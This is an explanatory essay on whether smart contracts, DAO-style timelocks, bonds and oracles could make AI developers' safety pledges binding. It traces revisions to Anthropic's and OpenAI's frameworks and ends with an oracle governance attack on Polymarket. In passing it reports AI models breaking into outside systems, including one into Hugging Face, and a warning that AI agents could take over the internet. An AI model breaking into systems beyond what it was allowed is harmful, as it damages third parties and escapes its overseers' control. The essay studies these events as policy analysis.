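# Lessons from decentralized autonomous organizations for self-enforcing AI safety commitments

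## What are smart contracts and DAOs, and what do AI developers promise?

A decentralized autonomous organization, or DAO, is a group that manages its funds and rules through programs on a blockchain, usually by members' votes. Since 2016 people have used DAOs to pool money and run financial services, trying to bind one another with rules that software carries out. AI developers bind themselves more loosely. About a dozen have published a safety framework, a policy stating which model capabilities would trigger which safeguards or pauses, but a developer can usually rewrite its own framework. Few published works treat DAOs and AI safety commitments together. The practical question connecting them is whether a developer could have software enforce part of its commitments, and whether that would be wise given how DAOs have fared.

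### Blockchains and smart contracts

A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers keep jointly. *The Law and Legality of Smart Contracts* contrasts it with a paper register in city hall. Every computer that runs the software holds a copy, and no central authority controls the network. The computers add new transactions in batches, called blocks. Each block includes a short code computed from the block before it, so altering an old entry would break the link to later blocks, and the other computers would reject the altered copy. Bitcoin uses its blockchain mainly to track who owns a currency. Ethereum, which launched in 2015, also stores and runs programs.

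A smart contract is a program that runs as written when someone calls it, and it can hold and move assets. The cryptographer Nick Szabo coined the term in the 1990s, before the technology existed, to describe building contractual terms into hardware and software to make a breach expensive. He considered the vending machine a primitive ancestor. It takes coins, dispenses a drink and the right change, and keeps the takings in a locked box. The arrangement holds as long as breaking into the box costs more than the box contains. Szabo also imagined a car loan in which the digital keys return to the bank when the borrower stops paying. He recognized that the program would need exceptions, because nobody should lose control of a car at speed on a freeway.

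A simple escrow shows the modern version. A buyer orders a machine part for $1,000 and sends the money, in digital currency, to a smart contract. If the courier confirms delivery by June 30, the contract pays the seller; otherwise it returns the money to the buyer. Neither party can withdraw the money in the meantime. The contract cannot detect a delivery itself, so it depends on an oracle, which is a person, group or device that reports facts about the outside world to a smart contract. In this case the oracle is the courier, and if the courier makes a mistake, the contract will still automatically pay the wrong party.

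With a small change, the escrow becomes a bond, which is money that someone locks in advance and forfeits if the oracle records a broken promise. Blockchain users call this forfeiture "slashing".

### How a DAO makes a decision

According to *Open Problems in DAOs* (Tan, Merk and colleagues, 2024), the idea of a DAO emerged around 2013, and by 2022 about 1.6 million participants were managing $16 billion across more than 13,000 DAOs. The most famous early DAO, an investment fund called The DAO, ended in 2016 with a fork of Ethereum. In a fork, some users move to a copy of a system with different rules or a different history.

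An imaginary DAO has ten million governance tokens, which are tradable tokens that give their holders votes, typically one per token. A member who wants the DAO to spend $200,000 on a security audit submits a proposal to its voting contract. The proposal contains an explanation for human readers and the exact payment instruction that the software will run if the vote succeeds. To keep out spam, the contract accepts proposals only from members who can vote with at least 100,000 tokens.

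Voting lasts five days. The contract counts the tokens each member held at one fixed moment, so nobody can vote and then pass their tokens to a friend to vote again. Voting closes with 500,000 votes in favor and 150,000 against. The contract then checks the quorum, the minimum support or turnout that makes a vote valid. This DAO requires 400,000 votes in favor, so the proposal passes, although holders of only 6.5 percent of the tokens took part.

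The approved proposal then enters a timelock, a compulsory delay before a change takes effect, which in this case lasts two days. Members who think the decision is a mistake or a theft can use the time to raise the alarm or withdraw their own money. Once the delay ends, anyone can trigger the payment by calling the contract. This doesn't require a treasurer's signature, and a treasurer can't block it.

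Many DAOs work less automatically than this. Members may vote on an ordinary website, without paying transaction fees, and leave the payment to a multisignature wallet, a smart contract that releases funds only when a set number of key holders approve, such as three out of five. Members expect the key holders to follow the vote, but the code doesn't force them to. Some systems also have a security council, a small elected or appointed group that can change the system quickly in an emergency. *Decentralized Organizations* (Gandorfer and Micheler, 2025) concludes that autonomy and decentralization are mainly aspirations among DAOs, and that using smart contracts does not determine whether a DAO works like a firm, with people giving orders, or like something else.

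Nobody can replace the code of an immutable contract, not even its programmers, whereas a named party or a vote can replace the code of an upgradeable one. Programmers usually make a system upgradeable by splitting it into two contracts. The first holds the assets, keeps a permanent address, and looks up its instructions in the second. Whoever can point the first contract to a new set of instructions can change every rule in the system without moving the assets, which makes that authority valuable to an attacker. Governance capture means gaining enough control of a decision process to turn it against the people it was meant to serve.

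### Safety frameworks and if-then commitments

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and the number of signatories later rose to 15 (*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, 2025). The companies agreed, among other things, to have people attack their models to find faults, to protect the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of unreleased models, and to report publicly on capabilities and limitations (White House, *Voluntary AI Commitments*). None of the commitments sets a level of danger at which a company would stop.

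At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies went further. They agreed to define thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable and, in the extreme, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below those thresholds. By mid-2024, three developers had such frameworks: Anthropic (Responsible Scaling Policy), OpenAI (Preparedness Framework) and Google DeepMind (Frontier Safety Framework). By December 2025, twelve companies had them, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The frameworks keep changing. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July 2026, and OpenAI was rewriting its framework a month later, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

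The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes if-then commitments as a key part of these documents. An if-then commitment is a promise to take a stated precaution if a stated danger sign appears. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, gave an example in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). The danger sign is a model whose coaching could give a malicious person without deep expertise a substantial chance, perhaps above 10 percent, of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. Testing for this directly would involve making the weapon, so developers instead give the model easier tasks, such as biology and chemistry questions, reasoning that a model that fails those is probably far from the threshold. If a model has the capability, the developer may release it only in a form that would reliably stop a determined person from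 getting such help, and may store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to steal it. A developer that cannot meet these conditions should not deploy or even keep the model, which in practice probably means pausing development as the threshold comes near.

A real case followed this pattern in August 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from deploying a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and requires safeguards for a "Critical" model even during development. In cybersecurity, one way for a model to count as Critical is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out this level of capability in Astra, an unreleased model. OpenAI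 tightened security, extended its monitoring and paused internal work with Astra that fell short of the new requirements.

Eleven days later, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused one kind of training for its latest models for two weeks and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI took these steps also in response to a separate incident, in which another of its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On September 1, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that Astra did meet the Critical threshold.

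So the commitment had real effects, but it depended on OpenAI's judgment at every step. The company wrote the threshold, ran the tests, weighed the results alongside expert opinion and chose which work to pause. No outside mechanism would have stopped the work if OpenAI had interpreted the same results differently.

### Three meanings of enforcement

Economists distinguish between "self-executing" and "self-enforcing" contracts, but writers on blockchains often call smart contracts both, as if the terms meant the same thing. Neither term means that a court will step in. Suppose a developer promises a rival that it will not release a model capable of serious cyberattacks until an outside tester has approved the safeguards.

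The developer could make this a self-executing pledge, a promise whose consequence follows automatically once a condition is recorded as met. It would lock $50 million in a smart contract as a bond and name the tester as oracle. If the tester reported a release without approval, the contract would send the money to a charity, and no manager could stop the payment. The developer could still release the model, because the contract controls only the money.

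A self-enforcing agreement is one that each party keeps because it gains more by keeping it than by breaking it. Such an agreement needs no software. In the economist Lester Telser's standard account, a party stops if and only if the immediate gain from stopping exceeds the expected present value of the gains from continuing (Telser 1980, the original article, *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements*). No outsider decides whether a party has violated the agreement. The injured party's only recourse is to end it (Telser 1987, a book chapter with the same title).

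The condition is easy to write down for a simple case. Let *g* be the immediate gain from breaking the agreement, *b* the yearly benefit of keeping it, starting next year, and *δ* a number below 1 that expresses how much a benefit one year away is worth today. The party keeps its word as long as

*g* ≤ *δb* + *δ*²*b* + *δ*³*b* + … = *δb* / (1 − *δ*).

If cooperation with the rival is worth $10 million a year and *δ* is 0.9, the right-hand side is $90 million. Telser's theory predicts that a developer that could earn an extra $120 million by releasing first will break the agreement.

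A bond can change that result, though this is an inference from Telser's condition, not part of his theory. A developer that breaks its promise would also lose the $50 million bond if the oracle records the breach. If the chance of that is 80 percent, the expected loss is $40 million, which raises the total expected cost of breach to $130 million, and the developer does better by keeping the promise. At 50 percent, the total is only $115 million, and the developer releases the model. A self-executing pledge may therefore help make an agreement self-enforcing, but only if the bond is large enough and the oracle is likely enough to record a breach.

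A court or regulator can compel someone to keep a legally enforceable promise, or penalize them for breaking it. Enforcement takes time because somebody must bring a case and somebody else must interpret the words. However, a judge can weigh circumstances the parties never thought of, while a program can make only the exceptions written into it. Some safety policies are now connected to law. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework explaining how its practices fit new requirements in California and the European Union, whereas Anthropic (2026) still described its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary framework.

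### Why software came into the discussion

Part of the reason is dissatisfaction with the existing pledges. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria and found many commitments too vague for an outsider to tell whether the company had kept them. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) objects that the laboratories themselves define safety, judge whether they have achieved it and interpret the results.

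The other part comes from game theory. The research agenda *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) discusses commitment problems, in which parties fail to cooperate because they cannot make credible threats or promises. Its main example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both do better if neither defects than if both do. Promising to cooperate does not help, because each player would still gain by breaking the promise. But if one player can bind itself to cooperate exactly when the other does, the other's best move is to cooperate. Two AI developers are in a similar position if each would slow down if it could be sure the other would too. The agenda lists smart contracts among the tools that might support such conditional commitments without a central authority.

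Later proposals dealt more directly with AI development. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) considers a future in which AI agents run AI companies and commit not to pass capability thresholds without safeguards. It cautions that smart contracts can handle only transactions that a blockchain can carry out, and that they are useless without a reliable digital connection to the relevant facts. In *Regulating AGI*, an essay for the Windfall Trust, Steve Omohundro argues for regulating advanced AI with "Provable Contracts", a generalization of smart contracts.

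*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes enforcing the rules in the computing hardware rather than on a blockchain. An owner could commit its devices to a set of rules for a fixed period and could not revoke them during that time. The devices could prove to a rival that the commitment was in force. Each side would renew well before its term ran out, so if one side didn't renew, the other would have some warning.

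## Why can AI developers walk away from their safety pledges?

A developer that can rewrite its own safety framework faces a problem that economists call time inconsistency, in which the best promise to make today may not be the best one to keep later. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described the problem in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), using the example of a flood plain. A government would prefer that nobody build houses there, so it announces that it will never pay for flood defenses. People would build elsewhere if they believed the announcement. But they foresee that once the houses exist, the government will prefer protecting them to letting them flood, so they build there anyway and the government pays. It changes course even though it has learned nothing new about floods, because it has no reason to carry out the threat once people have built.

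A developer can get many of the benefits of a safety pledge before it has to sacrifice much to keep it. When Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023, language models were little more than chat programs, so promising to pause if one became dangerous required almost no sacrifice. Such a promise can attract employees and reassure governments immediately. The sacrifice comes later, when a model approaches the threshold for pausing and a pause would mean losing ground to a rival.

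Developers also change pledges for better reasons, such as finding that a threshold is impossible to measure or that a required safeguard is useless. Kydland and Prescott's example, though not about AI, suggests how to tell these corrections from retreats. A revision is a correction if the developer has learned something that would have improved the original promise, and a retreat if it spares the developer a burden that the promise was always going to impose.

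### A race between two developers

Suppose developers A and B have each pledged to finish their safeguards before releasing a new model. Breaking the pledge means releasing early. The table gives invented profits in millions of dollars.

| | B keeps its pledge | B breaks its pledge |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps its pledge** | A 60, B 60 | A 0, B 80 |
| **A breaks its pledge** | A 80, B 0 | A 40, B 40 |

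This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each developer earns more by releasing early, whatever the other does, so both release early and earn 40 each, when they could have earned 60 each by waiting. The table leaves out harm to everyone else, which could make early release far worse for the public than for the two companies.

Now add a penalty that each developer pays if it breaks its pledge.

| Penalty | A's best choice if B keeps | A's best choice if B breaks |
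|---|---|---|
| None | Break (80 against 60) | Break (40 against 0) |
| $30 million | Keep (60 against 50) | Break (10 against 0) |
| $50 million | Keep (60 against 30) | Keep (0 against −10) |

With a penalty of $50 million, both developers wait regardless of what each expects the other to do. With a penalty of $30 million, A waits only if it expects B to wait, so the outcome depends on trust. As with the bond, the chance of paying also matters, so a $50 million fine with a 60 percent chance of being collected works like a $30 million fine that is certain to be collected.

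The penalty must apply to both developers. If only A faces a $50 million penalty, A keeps its pledge and earns nothing, while B releases early and earns $80 million. A developer that expects this has good reason not to bind itself alone, even if it would gladly sign an agreement that bound everyone.

### A model of pledges with sanctions

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) analyzes a longer race. Two developers compete over many rounds for a large prize, *B*, which goes to whichever completes *W* steps of development first. In each round, a developer works safely or unsafely. Safe work costs money and proceeds at speed 1, while unsafe work costs nothing extra and proceeds at a higher speed, *s*. A developer that wins by working unsafely has a probability *r* of suffering a disaster and losing everything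 it has gained.

When the prize *B* is much larger than the earnings along the way, two safe developers who need *W* rounds to finish each average about *B*/2*W* per round. Two unsafe developers work *s* times as fast but lose the prize with probability *r*, so each averages about (1 − *r*)*sB*/2*W*. The pair is better off being safe when *r* is greater than 1 − 1/*s*. But an unsafe developer racing a safe one doesn't have to share the prize, so unsafe conduct stays attractive until *r* reaches 1 − 1/(3*s*). If unsafe work is one and a half times as fast, these limits are about 33 and 78 percent. When the risk is between them, both developers would gain from safety, but competition pushes them toward unsafe work.

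Han and colleagues then let two developers commit to safe conduct before they start. The commitment takes effect only if both agree, and a developer that refuses can act unsafely without punishment. If a developer signs and then cheats, either its partner or an outside institution slows it down. A partner that punishes may also lose some speed. The model follows a population of developers that tend to copy the strategies that earn the most. The possible strategies include signing in bad faith and never signing.

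Voluntary commitments backed by sanctions produced considerably more safe behavior than punishment alone in the range where competition discourages it. They also didn't suppress risk-taking where speed is beneficial in the model, as punishing all unsafe conduct did. Han and colleagues concluded that such commitments give good outcomes in every short race they considered.

This result supports pledges with sanctions, but existing safety frameworks mostly lack sanctions. The model assumes that someone can detect a breach and slow the violator down, which nobody can easily do to a leading AI company. It also counts a disaster only as a loss to the developer that caused it. At the speeds above, a 5 percent chance of catastrophe would fall in the range where the model rates racing as better for everyone. That conclusion may be reasonable for a product whose failure hurts only its maker, but not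 for one that could help someone start a pandemic.

### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was the first of the frameworks and has the fullest public history. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public promise to build and release models that could cause catastrophic harm only with safeguards that kept the risks acceptable. It gave detailed instructions for models that needed ASL-3, a set of protections against misuse and against theft by most attackers other than states. If Anthropic could not implement these or equivalent interim measures, it would withdraw the model or, where the problem was security, delete its weights. It would also pause training any model at least as capable until the security measures were ready.

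A footnote weakened these commitments. If another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because its own models would then add little to the total risk. It would have to acknowledge the danger publicly and press the US government to regulate. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, traced this exception to the policy's first version, which allowed it only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic broadened the exception in the second version.

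Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026, removed the general promise to pause. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally." It still promises to maintain its ASL-3 protections, but protecting model weights against the most capable states is now one of the industry recommendations.

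Anthropic still makes two promises to delay, and both depend on its competitors. They apply only to models that could automate AI research or dramatically accelerate it. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good. Anthropic warns that it will often not have enough information to tell whether either case applies. It also says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances.

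Because of the escape clause, the old promise was never unconditional, but the default has changed. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards and could relax them if competitors were careless. It now starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if competitors are careful or far behind. When nobody can tell what competitors are doing, Anthropic may now go ahead, whereas the old text favored waiting.

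The rewrite came in the middle of a long series of revisions, which Anthropic records in a changelog.

| Version | Effective date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Original policy |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Replaced fixed tests with a general argument that a model is far from the thresholds; extended the interval between full assessments from three months to six |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Added a threshold for helping state weapons programs; dropped a promise to define tests for the next safety level in advance |
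| 2.2 | May 2025 | Excluded more kinds of insider from the thieves that ASL-3 security must stop |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Removed the general pause pledge; introduced regular Risk Reports and a public list of safety goals |
| 3.1 | April 2, 2026 | Clarified the threshold for automated AI research; stated that Anthropic remains free to pause |
| 3.2 | April 29, 2026 | Let Anthropic's oversight trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers |
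| 3.3 | May 26, 2026 | Revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | July 8, 2026 | Excluded cases where AI speeds up research but overall progress does not accelerate; limited the guaranteed audience for unredacted Risk Reports to 200 employees |

Anthropic's board approves changes to the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. Under version 2.2, the company had to publish a new version before it took effect. It may now publish on the same day, which gives outsiders no period to object beforehand, unlike a DAO's timelock.

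### Corrections and retreats

Anthropic's main argument for version 3.0, shown in the second table, is that if it paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic admits that this situation "has not yet arisen" and says it wants to prepare for it. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Firstpost reported a similar statement from the company, which cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

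Another reason Anthropic gave was that its thresholds had proved much more ambiguous in practice than it expected. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But passing them did not prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still ambiguous. By the time such a study ends, more powerful models are available. Anthropic also said that the strictest security might be impossible without government help, and that the political climate had turned against regulation.

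Critics saw the change as a broken promise. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute described the original policy as a pledge to stop building AI tools if their capabilities outran Anthropic's ability to control them. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments, and that some concluded no laboratory's safety commitments were worth anything. Model Republic recalled that Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had already argued in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because the investors and computing providers behind expensive training runs would not tolerate commitments that reduced their returns.

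Williams and Freund viewed the rewrite negatively at first but came to see it more positively. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. If it had kept the pledge and relied on the escape clause, it would have had an incentive to claim that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. They preferred an honest statement of what the company would do. They still worried that dropping the pledge made the release of unacceptably risky models more likely, and that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without the new reporting.

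Their defense is a good argument for candor, but by the test taken from Kydland and Prescott, dropping the pause pledge in version 3.0 was a retreat rather than a correction. By Anthropic's own account, it recognized when it wrote the original policy that one company would probably find the later safeguards difficult or impossible to achieve alone. It hoped that governments would be helping by then. They were not, and the company gave up the pledge over a difficulty it had foreseen. The company did discover that the thresholds were ambiguous, but that called for better thresholds or more caution near them.

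Anthropic also made a less noticed change to its safety policy. The old version required the company to explain in writing how it had reduced the risk of a model pursuing harmful goals of its own, once that model could do the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that its latest model had not reached this level but that ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, it removed the threshold in version 3.0 of the policy, dropping the obligation just as it was about to apply. The public may not have lost much information, because Anthropic had already published a report on the danger of sabotage by that model and its new Risk Reports cover similar ground.

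Other revisions look like corrections. Version 3.1 clarified whether "doubling the rate of progress" referred to AI capabilities or to researchers' productivity, and version 3.2 increased outside scrutiny of the company. The Risk Reports in version 3.0 also improved on the old policy, because they cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally and require the company to explain why it chose to proceed.

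Several cases are harder to classify. In 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had completed a round of tests three days late, and then doubled the permitted interval. It said frequent deadlines had led to rushed and less reliable tests, which is plausible, but a longer deadline is also easier to meet. Version 2.2, which excluded more insiders, took effect in May 2025, the same month Anthropic first activated ASL-3 protections. The company argued that theft by a few employees would hardly affect the risks in question. That may well be right, but an outsider would find the argument easier to trust if Anthropic had made it a year earlier.

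### The rest of the industry

Other developers have moved in the same direction. OpenAI's 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework let the company adjust its requirements if a competitor released a risky model without comparable safeguards. Like Anthropic's old footnote, the clause can free a company from its own rules when a competitor is careless.

The broadest comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). Seven outside reviewers used public documents and a survey to grade nine companies on 37 indicators. They found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally as their models approached danger thresholds. One reviewer judged that Google DeepMind had effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework. Another said Anthropic's retreat had undermined frameworks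 "across the board".

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that the institute campaigns for strong action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. This matters more for the grades, which depend on judgment, than for the finding about pause pledges, which anyone can check by comparing versions of the frameworks. The published texts support that finding in Anthropic's case.

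On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the accord calls for companies to monitor their models' capabilities and conduct during training and deployment, and to have both an internal team and an outside auditor check that the controls work. It also calls for an independent board committee to make sure that the company fixes any problems.

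These are useful precautions, but the accord creates no new regulatory requirements and names no penalty for a company that ignores it. Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that companies were accepting responsibility. In the race between A and B, the accord may make each developer's conduct easier to see, but it reduces the profits from breaking a pledge only by whatever a company loses in reputation.

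### Models held back in 2026

Developers held models back in 2026, though not always by choice. Anthropic's Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, according to the Future of Life Institute. In June, Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, a successor with safeguards. Within days, the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend the model on national security grounds. Similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol model. OpenAI's training pauses in August were voluntary.

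The leaders of the largest laboratories then called for slower AI development. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet within as little as six months. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Elon Musk of xAI, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all endorsed the essay's general direction within nine hours. Altman also said that OpenAI would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do. Rubio-Licht (2026) reported in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were already discussing an industry body to test advanced models before deployment.

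The leaders had not agreed on what "slow" meant, and Amodei wrote that democracies could slow down only as much as their companies' lead over China's allowed. Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to act without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they did not, people would know their statements were a bid for regulation that favored them or an election-season trick.

Anthropic then took a costly step without waiting for a competitor to take it first. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company brought in outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's, and that on November 30 Amodei announced it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that would include speed limits on AI systems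 improving themselves. Amodei still called a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, so the pause on release is not the pause on training that Anthropic once promised.

### Reputation as an enforcer

Amodei calls his theory of why a company might do this the "Race to the Top". A company known for a responsible practice attracts good employees, and competitors adopt the practice to avoid losing them. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice decided their choice, and writes that those companies almost always become more interested in it. Customers and journalists can have a similar effect. In Telser's terms, a good reputation is part of the continuing benefit that a company would lose by behaving badly.

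Some evidence fits the theory, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted policies similar to Anthropic's first one within months. But Amodei is describing his own company's strategy, and employees may reward a practice that is easy to copy more readily than one that makes a company lose its lead. The same mechanism could also spread weaker commitments, as Williams and Freund feared.

Reputation did little to protect the pause pledges. Anthropic drew harsh criticism after version 3.0 but kept its overall grade of C+ and its first place in the Future of Life Institute's index. This is only a rough measure of its reputation, since the index covers many other practices. Still, a company that announces and explains a weaker promise has not been caught cheating, and if its competitors are doing the same, employees and customers have no better company to choose.

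Outsiders also cannot punish what they do not know about. As Basu noted, the New York Times revealed on the day of the White House accord that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Any penalty to OpenAI's reputation therefore came after the models had already done damage.

Anthropic's pause in November is better evidence that reputation matters, but it came when other pressures were unusually strong. Several developers had disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems, and members of Congress had demanded action before the midterm elections. The Commerce Department's order in June had shown that the government could halt a release. In September, Berkowitz suggested that putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. Anthropic's leaders may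 also have been sincerely worried. All of these were reasons to pause, so we cannot tell from the pause how much reputation contributed or whether it would be enough when other pressures are weaker.

Anthropic stopped releasing new advanced models nine months after it gave up its general pledge to pause, which shows that a developer may hold a model back without having promised to. The pause should count in Anthropic's favor, but it gives competitors little to rely on, because the company can resume whenever it judges the time is right. At the $30 million penalty in the example, A waits only if it expects B to wait as well. If B pauses voluntarily, A can see what B is doing now, but A needs to know what B will do when its next model is ready.

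## Which parts of a safety pledge could code carry out?

A smart contract could make B's future conduct easier to predict, but only by acting on something the contract controls. Dividing a pledge into five parts helps show how much of it a contract could carry out. The condition is the event that triggers the promise, such as a model passing a danger threshold. Measurement is gathering evidence about the condition, and judgment is deciding whether the evidence shows that the condition has been met. The consequence is what must happen next. The fifth part is the asset or switch that the consequence acts on, such as a sum of money or the controls that put a model online.

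The table divides four invented pledges in this way.

| Pledge | Condition | Measurement | Judgment | Consequence | Asset or switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give $20 million a year to safety research | January 1 arrives | The blockchain's own clock | None | Pay the money | Money in a smart contract |
| Publish test results within 30 days of a release | 30 days have passed | Look for the report | Is the report complete and honest? | Publish the results | The company's files |
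| Pause the release of a model that could help a novice build a biological weapon | The model has the capability | Tests and laboratory trials | Do the results show a serious risk? | Keep the model offline | The company's servers |
| Keep model weights adequately secure | Security falls short | Inspections and simulated break-ins | What is adequate? | Fix the weakness or delete the weights | The company's servers and staff |

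Code could carry out only the research funding pledge from start to finish. The developer deposits $100 million, and the contract sends $20 million to a list of named institutes every January for five years. If nobody can replace the code, the developer cannot back out. The contract needs no further judgment once the developer has chosen the institutes, but it would also keep paying an institute that had stopped doing useful work. A pledge of 1 percent of revenue would be harder to automate, because somebody would have to report the revenue.

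Code could carry out part of the publication pledge. The developer could record a fingerprint of its test report on a blockchain. The fingerprint is a short code, like those that link the blocks, that changes if anyone edits the file. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, suggest a similar permanent record of the principles that developers train their models to follow, so that outsiders could see how those principles change. But a fingerprint doesn't show whether a report is misleading, and no contract can make a company write the report; it can only take a bond if the report doesn't appear.

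Some test results are too dangerous to publish in full. Allen and colleagues describe oracles that let someone prove one fact from a private record without revealing the rest. A loan applicant, for example, could prove to a lender that her bank's website gives her a credit score above 700. In one design, she and the oracle each hold only part of the key that protects the connection to the bank, so she cannot forge the bank's reply. A developer could similarly prove that a testing institute had rated its model below a threshold, while keeping the test's biology questions secret. The proof would not show whether the institute had tested the model well.

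The security pledge depends on the word "adequately". A developer could replace the pledge with one that is easier to check, such as a promise that an outside team will try for a month to steal a dummy file from the servers and fail. An oracle can report that result as yes or no. But this promise is narrower, and a developer could keep it by blocking that team's usual methods while remaining exposed to a foreign intelligence service.

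### Why a contract cannot hold back a model

A DAO's vote can change a trading fee directly because the fee is a number stored in a smart contract. Allen and colleagues point out that this link between a vote and its effect is "broken" for AI models, which exist outside the blockchain. A model is a file on computers that its developer runs, so a contract can take the bond but cannot stop an engineer from releasing the model.

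The developer could give up some of its control over the switch. Companies that store cryptocurrency for others already split a key among several holders so that nobody has the whole key, much as a multisignature wallet divides approval. A developer could encrypt a model's weights and give outsiders enough shares of the key to block a release. But the developer had the unencrypted weights during training and cannot easily prove that it kept no copy. To rule out a hidden copy, the lock would have to be in the training hardware from the start.

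### The oracle problem

All these pledges except the research money need somebody to report facts to the contract. This creates the oracle problem, which is that a blockchain can protect a report from tampering once it arrives but cannot make the report true. In an example from Allen and colleagues, an oracle can guarantee that a weather report came from a particular website, but not that it is raining in New York. Many oracles use a committee of servers that fetch the data separately and combine their answers, which works if only a small enough fraction of the servers are dishonest. Committees are useful for share prices and temperatures, but less useful for finding out whether a company has broken a promise, because no website lists the answer.

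Prediction markets have more experience with questions of that kind. On Polymarket, people trade claims that pay out if some event happens, so a wrong ruling gives money to the wrong people. Polymarket leaves many of these rulings to UMA, a system in which someone proposes an answer and posts a bond. According to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), the answer stands if nobody objects within a set period of two hours to two days. If somebody objects, holders of UMA's token vote, which takes another two to four days, and the system penalizes those who vote incorrectly.

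Disputes are rare, though one became notorious. *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (Nechepurenko, 2026) counted 1,604 of them against 159,447 proposed answers, or about 1 percent.

In March 2025, a Polymarket market on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April had about $7 million in trading. The Block's *Polymarket says governance attack by UMA whale to hijack a bet’s resolution* (2025) reported that the odds of "yes" jumped from 9 to 100 percent between March 24 and 25, although Ukraine had not agreed. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) recounts that someone proposed "yes" prematurely, someone else challenged it, and the vote upheld it anyway. A large holder of UMA tokens had swayed the vote, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses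 refunds*. Polymarket admitted that the ruling went against its users' expectations but did not refund them. UMA's supporters denied that it was an attack.

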